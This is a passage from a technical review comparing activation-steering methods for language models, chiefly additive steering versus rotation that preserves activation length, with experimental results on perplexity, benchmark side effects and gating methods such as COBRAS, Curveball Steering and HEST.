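$$\Delta \text{CE} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

where the last term is the variance of the log-odds over possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the cost. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven real language models, measuring cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. They found the predicted U-shape around zero in every model. At large strengths cross-entropy levelled off, as it must once the output no longer depends on the prompt. The probability of the concept mostly followed an S-shape, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely next token.

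Because perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, a quadratic rise in cross-entropy makes perplexity grow much faster. Strict rotation's perplexity ratios at scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to rises in cross-entropy of about 0.5, 2.1 and 5.0. To reach the same scores from zero, addition would need coefficients of 0.31, 0.58 and 0.98 times the radius. If the rise in cross-entropy were proportional to the square of these coefficients, it would grow by factors of 3.4 and 2.9 between these points, and it actually grew by about 3.9 and 2.4. The quadratic law holds only for small strengths, and averaging ratios over models distorts them, so the agreement could be partly luck. Still, the results look more like a smoothly accelerating rise than a sudden collapse at some critical angle.

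The theory doesn't show whether to restore the radius after adding a steering vector, because its simplified model has no normalization. Taimeskhanov and colleagues consider normalization only for extremely large coefficients, where plain addition makes the activation so large that the outputs of later modules barely change it. If the radius were restored, those modules could still change the activation, but they would receive the same input at every edited token.

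### Why would a longer activation help?

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's radius determines how much information it can carry. Strict rotation keeps the radius fixed, so turning an activation strongly toward a concept leaves less room for the context that the model needs to write coherently, whereas an activation with a larger radius could carry both.

The geometry partly supports this idea. If an activation has a radius of 100 and starts perpendicular to the concept direction, rotating it to a score of 0.7 shrinks its perpendicular component from 100 to 71. Addition that reaches the same score leaves that component at 100 and adds 98 along the concept direction.

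But the next module reads a normalized copy of the activation, in which the concept takes up the same share in both cases. So any extra capacity in a longer activation is missing from the copy that modules read.

The radius can have an effect only through the skip path, where a longer activation dilutes what later modules write. After a strong edit, those modules receive inputs unlike any in training, and much of what they write may be wrong. Diluting these errors helps protect the context already in the activation. If a module writes an unhelpful vector of length 20, that vector is 28% as long as the context left by rotation (71 units), but only 20% as long as the context left by matched addition (100 units).

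This account also explains the top row of the radius table. At a score of 0.1, activations have barely moved, so later modules should still be writing useful outputs, and diluting those outputs should do slight harm. Perplexity did rise a little with the radius in that row, from 1.10 to 1.12. In a rough parallel from training, *SiameseNorm* reports that rescaling a model's token embeddings from a length of about 2 to about 45, which dilutes what the early blocks write, raised its perplexity by 0.4.

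The capacity hypothesis and the skip-path account are compatible, since dilution could be how a longer activation preserves information. It is still unknown which of the later modules' outputs cause the harm. Steering at different depths would test the skip-path account as a whole, but Aparin and Gaintseva steered at only one depth. Radius should have no effect when the edit comes after the last block, because only the final normalization follows, and a larger effect when the edit comes earlier.

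Another test would use a model in which a module's influence doesn't depend on the radius. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) proposes a design meant to remove this dependence, which otherwise makes layers unequal in influence as the residual stream grows. If the skip-path account is right, changing a steered activation's radius should matter much less in such a model.

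### Why does radius matter for some methods and not others?

Leaving the extra length in place helps greatly when every token has to reach the same high score, but hardly at all when every token receives the same vector. The skip path works the same way in both cases, so dilution alone can't explain the difference. Several explanations are possible, but nobody has tested them.

The most specific one involves the first token in Llama and Qwen models, which has an outsized activation and serves as an attention sink. Adding a fixed vector barely turns this activation, but strict rotation, matched addition and the fixed angular step all turn it by the full amount their settings specify. The activation is typically still outsized three quarters of the way through the model. Once it is turned, attention heads that rely on it might write unusual vectors into all the later tokens.

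Combined with dilution, this could account for the whole pattern. Lengthening the ordinary tokens would weaken the faulty attention outputs, so radius would matter for matched addition and strict rotation. With plain or restored addition, attention would keep working, so there would be little faulty output to weaken. The fixed angular step would do badly because it turns the first token without lengthening anything. Repeating the radius sweep with the first token left unedited could test this explanation. If it is right, perplexity should fall sharply and the effect of radius should shrink.

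Alternatively, radius may matter only once a model is already badly damaged. In the sweep, it also made little difference at a score of 0.3. A fixed vector that brings the average score to 0.7 still leaves some tokens, especially those with long activation vectors, much closer to their original direction. Those tokens may preserve enough context to keep perplexity down, leaving less damage for a longer radius to repair.

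The matching procedure might also contribute. Aparin and Gaintseva tuned the strength of plain addition on activations from the concept datasets but measured perplexity on Wikipedia. Strict rotation reaches a score of 0.7 on any text, whereas adding a fixed vector reaches it only on average, and only where radii and starting scores resemble those it was tuned on. If Wikipedia's tokens had longer activations, the fixed vector would turn them less, and the comparison would no longer be at equal angles.

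Choosing a separate strength for each token is not harmful in itself. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared a fixed coefficient with two methods that move each token to a target component along a direction. When steering toward honesty, the fixed coefficient made output less natural at high strengths, as measured by the unsteered model's cross-entropy. The targeted methods had their lowest cross-entropy near the strength that worked best. However, they targeted a component rather than an angle, so a token with an unusually large activation would not need a correspondingly large edit.

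### Comparisons by other researchers

No other study from 2026 compares rotation and addition at equal angles and high strengths, but several compare them in other ways. The best evidence for rotation comes from Nguyen and colleagues, whose COAST method keeps the radius fixed and searches the activations with a chosen concept score for the one that disturbs other features least. When both methods had the same effect on refusal, COAST scored up to 20 points higher than addition on general benchmarks.

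COAST behaves almost exactly like ordinary rotation along the shortest arc. Averaged over the range of strengths, the two differed by at most 0.33 points in benchmark accuracy in each of four models, and their perplexities were also close. So COAST's lead over addition probably has little to do with its choice of activation, and ordinary rotation would presumably outperform addition too.

This seems to contradict Aparin and Gaintseva, but the experiments differ. Nguyen and colleagues matched the methods by behaviour, not by angle. They also averaged their measure of disturbance over all layers, which suggests that they edited many layers at once. A single additive coefficient would then be too strong in some layers and too weak in others, and the added vectors would accumulate along the skip path. A target score avoids both problems. Matched addition would avoid the first, but Nguyen and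 colleagues didn't test it.

Xenos and colleagues found a large advantage for addition over Angular Steering, which rotates in a fixed plane. They reported the strongest effect each method achieved while fluency and relevance to the prompt both stayed above 85%. A judge model scored the effect from 0 to 100:

| Property | Model | Unsteered | Addition | Angular Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.5 | 58.6 | 18.1 |
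| Emotions | Qwen3-8B | 19.7 | 61.9 | 22.3 |
| Emotions | Gemma-2-9B-it | 23.2 | 78.9 | 27.2 |
| Personality traits | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.9 | 75.2 | 68.2 |
| Personality traits | Qwen3-8B | 67.7 | 77.2 | 70.2 |
| Personality traits | Gemma-2-9B-it | 60.7 | 77.2 | 62.8 |

In experiments by Xenos and colleagues, Angular Steering barely changed the models' behaviour. This is probably due more to the fixed plane, which may contain only a small part of each activation, than to rotation itself. Xenos and colleagues also steered at one layer per model, whereas the original method rotates activations before every module. These results are a good reason to doubt Angular Steering in this setting, but they don't show how it would compare with addition at the same angle.

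Increasing the strength doesn't reliably increase the effect with addition either. In the sycophancy experiments by Chen and colleagues, the rank correlation between additive strength and behaviour averaged −0.12. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the rate of honest answers rose at moderate strengths, fell sharply at higher ones and partly recovered at the highest. But Dalili and colleagues found that on UltraFeedback, a test of general response quality, the win rate of models steered by addition often improved as the strength increased.

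Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, make the comparison fair in another way, by matching methods on their side effects. They steer the model on neutral sentences and measure how far its next-token predictions shift, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then compare edits that cause the same shift. Unlike matching by angle, this shows how much control a method gives for a given amount of disturbance.

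They applied the idea to addition and to a gated rotation modelled on Spherical Steering, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They mainly studied which direction steers best, and did not rank the two methods. They also allowed only tiny side effects, of about 0.001 to 0.003 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). By comparison, strict rotation at a score of 0.1, the mildest setting in the radius sweep, raised cross-entropy by about 0.1 nats. At strengths low enough to keep side effects that tiny, addition and rotation produce nearly the same activation.

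Giving both methods the difference in means could favour addition if the best direction depends on the method. With rotation, Sadeghi and Becker found that some directions steered truthfulness better than the difference in means did, by 73% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 40% in Qwen3.5-9B. With addition, the gains were only 1% and 10%. But for some of these directions, the gate let through more steering on the test questions than on the neutral sentences, which inflated their apparent advantage. Sadeghi and Becker did not run a rotation without the gate, so they could not separate the gate's effect from the rotation's.

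## Does staying on the sphere keep activations realistic?

Preserving an activation's length does little to keep it within the range that later layers received in training, though that is one argument for doing so. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so fixing its length still leaves 4,095 degrees of freedom. A vector of the right length in a random direction lies on the sphere, but it would be nearly perpendicular to any given real activation and unlike the inputs the later layers received in training.

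### The occupied part of the sphere

Real activations are anisotropic, meaning they vary much more along some directions than others. They fill a small, uneven part of the sphere, and activations from different kinds of text lie in different regions.

Dalili and colleagues scored prompts by how close the direction of their last activation was to activations from TruthfulQA. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random MMLU prompt scored as less familiar than a random TruthfulQA prompt 100% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rate was 97.8% for GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), and 89.9% and 83.8% for the trivia datasets TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Prompt format explains some of this, because the MMLU and GSM8K prompts contained worked examples and the trivia prompts reused TruthfulQA's instruction. But all of the separation is in direction, since the score ignores length.

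Some concepts also lie along curves in activation space. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the days of the week form a circle and that activations form helices in models solving modular arithmetic.

Suppose each day's activation has a shared part of length 100, plus a part of length 30 that points to the day's place on a circle. Halfway along the circle from Monday to Thursday, the second part still has length 30. The straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the circle, and at its midpoint the second part has length of only about 7, so the activation hardly represents any day. Rotation has the same problem, because the great-circle arc between the two activations passes through the same directions as the straight line.

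*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes steering as a choice of geometry for activation space. In flat geometry, all directions and regions are equally valid, while the alternatives base distances on naturally occurring activations or on the model's outputs. A sphere is barely more informative than flat space by that standard, because all directions are still equally valid.

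Raval and colleagues tried to measure the curvature directly. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations into short codes and reconstruct them. For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, they used the autoencoders to estimate the shortest connecting path that stays near real data, then divided its length by the straight-line distance. Many ratios were well above 1, and they differed between concepts.

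This is weaker evidence of curvature than it looks. The paper's formula divides a length in activation space by a distance between codes. A flat space that the decoder stretches by a factor of two would therefore also have a ratio of 2. Even if both were measured in the same units, a plain sphere would give a ratio of 1.11 for two activations at right angles.

### Turning the rest of the activation

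Strict rotation moves an activation toward the concept direction $d$ and keeps the direction $v$ of everything else. To test whether keeping $v$ matters, Aparin and Gaintseva turned it by an angle $\delta$ toward a new direction $q$, perpendicular to both $d$ and $v$:

$$h' = r\left(\gamma\, d + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,(\cos\delta\; v + \sin\delta\; q)\right)$$

The radius $r$ and the concept score $\gamma$ are the same for every $\delta$, so neither can explain a change in the model's behaviour. The table gives perplexity relative to $\delta = 0$, for turns of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) and 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees) either way:

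| Direction $q$ | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| Concept direction from another dataset | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| High-variance direction | 1.43 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.32 |
| All | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.23 |

MMLU accuracy fell by 0.3 points at the smaller angle and by 1.2 to 1.4 points at the larger one. Task scores changed by at most 1.3 points. So two activations can both have the right length and concept score, and one can still be noticeably worse than the other.

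Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the great-circle arc is both the shortest path and the one that matters to the model, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. The arc leads to the point with the target score that is closest to the original activation, so any turn away from it makes the total edit larger, and larger edits usually do more damage. The result is good evidence for preserving the rest of the activation, but it doesn't show that the activations along the arc are realistic.

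The high-variance row is the most interesting. Natural activations vary most along these directions, so a turn along them should produce an activation that looks fairly ordinary, yet it did the most harm. The likely reason is that these directions carry much of the context. Turning along one could yield a perfectly realistic activation for some other sentence. If so, realism alone is the wrong target for a steering method, because the edited activation also has to fit the text the model is processing. (The averages rest on only two random, two high-variance and four cross-dataset cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

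### Harmless and harmful departures

Editing activations to test what they represent raises a similar problem in research on how models work. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Both coordinate values occur naturally, but never together. Rotation carries the same risk because it combines a new concept component with the old context.

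Grant and colleagues then examined three common kinds of edit in real models, including one that uses a difference in means. In each case, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than two natural samples differed from each other.

They regard a departure as harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. For a weight matrix $W$ applied to an activation $h$, a change $u$ is harmless if $Wu = 0$, because then $W(h + u) = Wh$. A departure is harmful, or "pernicious", if it activates pathways the model doesn't normally use, or if it causes changes in behaviour that appear only with some other input. Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim being made. A change in an activation's length, for instance, is harmless to claims about the next module but can matter for claims about the final output.

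This fits the milder damage from random turns, since later layers may respond less to most random directions. It also means distance from natural data is by itself a poor measure of harm. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that Grant and colleagues did not settle how to tell the two kinds of departure apart, and that in a real network nobody knows in advance which edits succeed for the right reason. As a precaution, Grant and colleagues trained their edits with an extra penalty for leaving the natural distribution. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the departures without making the edits less accurate.

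Someone steering a model may not care whether it produces the intended behaviour through its usual mechanism. Dormant changes are a more practical concern. For example, steering a model to be more truthful could leave it unable to do arithmetic, and a test of truthfulness wouldn't detect this.

### Recomputing the direction along the way

Most steering methods pick one direction and keep it fixed. In *ODESteer*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) interpret addition as one large step along a flow and replace it with several small steps. They fit a nonlinear classifier that estimates how much more typical an activation is of the desired examples than of the undesired ones. Each step moves the activation in the direction that raises this estimate fastest, which the method recomputes before the next step. The steps are straight lines in flat space, and the radius can change. *ODESteer* reports gains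 of 5.7% on TruthfulQA and 2.5% on UltraFeedback, which tests general response quality.

Dalili and colleagues apply a similar idea on the sphere in COBRAS, which they published in July 2026. They start from a Schrödinger bridge, the random motion that carries the undesired activations to the desired ones while departing as little as possible from aimless diffusion over the sphere. In practice, the method computes a plan that links each undesired example to desired ones, favouring short arcs while giving every example in a group the same total weight. The steering direction at the current activation $x$ (rescaled to length 1) is then

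$$\sum_i w_i^+ \log_x(h_i^+) \;-\; \sum_j w_j^- \log_x(h_j^-)$$

Here $\log_x(h)$ is an arrow that starts at $x$, points along the great-circle arc to the example $h$ and is as long as that arc. The first sum pulls the activation toward desired examples and the second pushes it away from undesired ones. Examples have larger weights if they are close to $x$ or if the plan links them to examples that are.

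The activation moves in this direction in ten short arcs, with a fresh direction each time, and then returns to its original radius. The total distance is

$$T \cdot s \cdot g \cdot \theta_0$$

where $T$ is the chosen strength, $\theta_0$ is the starting angle to the ordinary difference-in-means direction, and $s$ is an alignment gate adapted from Spherical Steering. With $T = 0.65$, an activation that starts at 90 degrees has $s = 0.5$ and travels about 29 degrees if $g = 1$.

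The last factor, $g$, is the support gate, which reduces steering on unfamiliar prompts. It compares the prompt's familiarity score with those of a reference set. Let $\rho$ be the share of reference prompts that are more familiar than the current one, and let $p$ be a chosen cut-off. Then

$$g = \min\left(1, \frac{1 - \rho}{1 - p}\right)$$

With $p = 0.7$, a prompt less familiar than 85% of the reference set receives half the usual steering, and a prompt less familiar than the entire set receives none. The method computes $g$ once, at the end of the prompt, and uses that value for the whole answer.

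Dalili and colleagues tested COBRAS on four base models, with the support gate switched off for the main comparison. These are the percentages of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative:

| Model | Unsteered | Addition | ODESteer | Spherical Steering | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 37.9 | 32.1 | 37.7 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 60.8 | 66.4 |
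| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 61.4 | 69.7 |

COBRAS had the highest average for every model, but only its lead on Llama was clearly larger than the variation between runs. On UltraFeedback, its answers beat those of the unsteered model 52% to 60% of the time, compared with 44% to 52% for Spherical Steering. It also reduced the toxicity of continuations by 41% to 54%.

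Staying on the sphere did not by itself give an advantage. Spherical Steering clearly outperformed addition only on Llama, and on Qwen it did worse than no steering. ODESteer, which does not constrain activations to the sphere, outperformed Spherical Steering on Mistral and Qwen and scored one point lower on Llama.

### What steering costs on other tasks

The same methods, fitted on TruthfulQA, had very different effects on tasks that have nothing to do with truthfulness. Dalili and colleagues tested them on Llama-3.1-8B with and without a simpler gate, which reduces steering when a prompt is far from its nearest undesired examples:

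| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Addition | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| Addition, gated | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| ODESteer | 62.5% | 20.4% | 60.4% |
| ODESteer, gated | 58.2% | 49.5% | 61.6% |
| Spherical Steering | 63.5% | 1.0% | 45.5% |
| Spherical Steering, gated | 61.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| COBRAS, gated | 63.6% | 47.7% | 61.6% |

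Without a gate, the two methods that preserve the radius did the most damage, and both almost eliminated the model's ability to solve arithmetic problems. An activation can therefore stay exactly on the sphere and still be useless to the model. The methods may have turned activations by different angles, so this result doesn't show that rotation is more harmful than addition.

The gate restored nearly all of the lost accuracy for every method but lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points. It did so by barely changing the activations. With COBRAS's own support gate at $p = 0.7$, the average steering strength was 7.3% of normal on GSM8K and zero on MMLU. It was 50% on Natural Questions and 31% on TriviaQA, so the gate also removes much of the steering on factual questions, where truthfulness presumably matters.

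The simpler gate is also hard to tune. A slightly looser setting raised COBRAS's TruthfulQA score from 65.5% to 69.2% but cut its GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. The support gate was less sensitive to its setting. Raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 improved TruthfulQA from 62.1% to 66.3% and lowered GSM8K from 49.7% to 43.6%.

Dalili and colleagues also removed parts of COBRAS one at a time, with $p = 0.7$:

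| Version | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.6% | 49.5% | 61.6% |
| Flat geometry | 61.5% | 15.1% | 61.6% |
| Equal weights for all examples | 62.9% | 49.7% | 61.6% |
| No alignment gate | 34.3% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| No support gate | 67.6% | 0.6% | 44.4% |

The two gates matter far more than the transport plan, since giving every example the same weight lowered the TruthfulQA score by only 0.7 points. Removing the alignment gate lowered the score partly by making the steering stronger, but the score was still only 50.4% with the strength reduced to compensate.

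Most of the flat version's drop in performance is on GSM8K, and Dalili and colleagues attribute that to the gate. Measuring familiarity by straight-line distance, which also depends on length, let much more steering through on arithmetic prompts. Spherical distance may therefore be better for recognizing unfamiliar prompts, but that doesn't show that the sphere is a better path for steering. On TruthfulQA itself, the flat version scored only about two points lower.

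COBRAS slows generation by 32% with ten steps. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps cuts the slowdown to 7% but lowers the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points.

### Following curves other than the sphere

Curveball Steering estimates the shape of the data using kernel principal component analysis, which describes activations by curved coordinates instead of straight axes. It converts an activation to these coordinates, adds a difference in means there, and converts the result back, so a straight step in the new coordinates becomes a curved path in activation space. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the coordinates didn't capture, which is a sensible precaution given the off-arc results.

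Raval and colleagues first tested this on artificial data from patches of a sphere. Straight-line steering did about as well when the curvature was low and much worse when it was high. However, they raised the curvature by shrinking the sphere while keeping the same range of steering strengths, so the same push became larger relative to the data. They didn't test rotation, the obvious method for data on a sphere.

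The results in language models were mixed. Raval and colleagues measured the largest effect each method could produce in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. On questions with two possible answers, Curveball Steering had the larger effect in seven of eight cases. It raised Llama's probability of choosing a power-seeking answer by 47 points, compared with 16 for straight-line steering. When the models wrote freely and a judge scored the tone, Curveball Steering had the larger effect in three of eight comparisons, the smaller effect in four, and tied in one. It raised Llama's rudeness score by 26 points, while straight-line steering raised it by 86. These scores measure the size of the effect, not the quality of the text, so they can't show whether curved paths keep activations more realistic.

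In hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits branching structures such as trees. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, reason that a solution to a maths problem branches at the few tokens where the model is unsure what to write next. They train a probe that maps an ordinary model's activations into hyperbolic space, using only the entropy of the model's next-token predictions as a label. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, their method, HEST, moves the mapped point along a hyperbolic shortest path toward greater certainty, then looks for a change to the real activation that produces this move.

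HEST improved average accuracy in all six combinations of three models and two maths benchmarks, by 0.08 to 1.07 points, while typically editing 0.8% to 3.0% of tokens. One point on the smaller benchmark is five problems, so the most convincing result comes from a full test set of 5,000 problems, where accuracy rose from 75.82% to 76.78%. HEST corrected 134 wrong answers in that set and made 86 correct answers wrong, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Adding a fixed vector at every token reduced accuracy in all six combinations.

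Zhang and colleagues also compared directions while holding the tokens and typical edit size fixed. HEST gained 0.64 points on average, while a fixed direction lost 0.22 and a flat version of the probe lost 0.21. The comparison somewhat favours HEST because they chose the edit size to suit it. The choice of tokens also mattered. In one model, a step of the same size gained 1.8 points when applied only at uncertain tokens but lost 0.2 when applied to every token.

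HEST was not compared with spherical steering. In that experiment, a typical edit was 6% as long as the activation, so it could turn the activation by at most 3.4 degrees. Addition and rotation are almost the same edit at such a small angle, so the gains must come from which tokens the method edits and in which direction.
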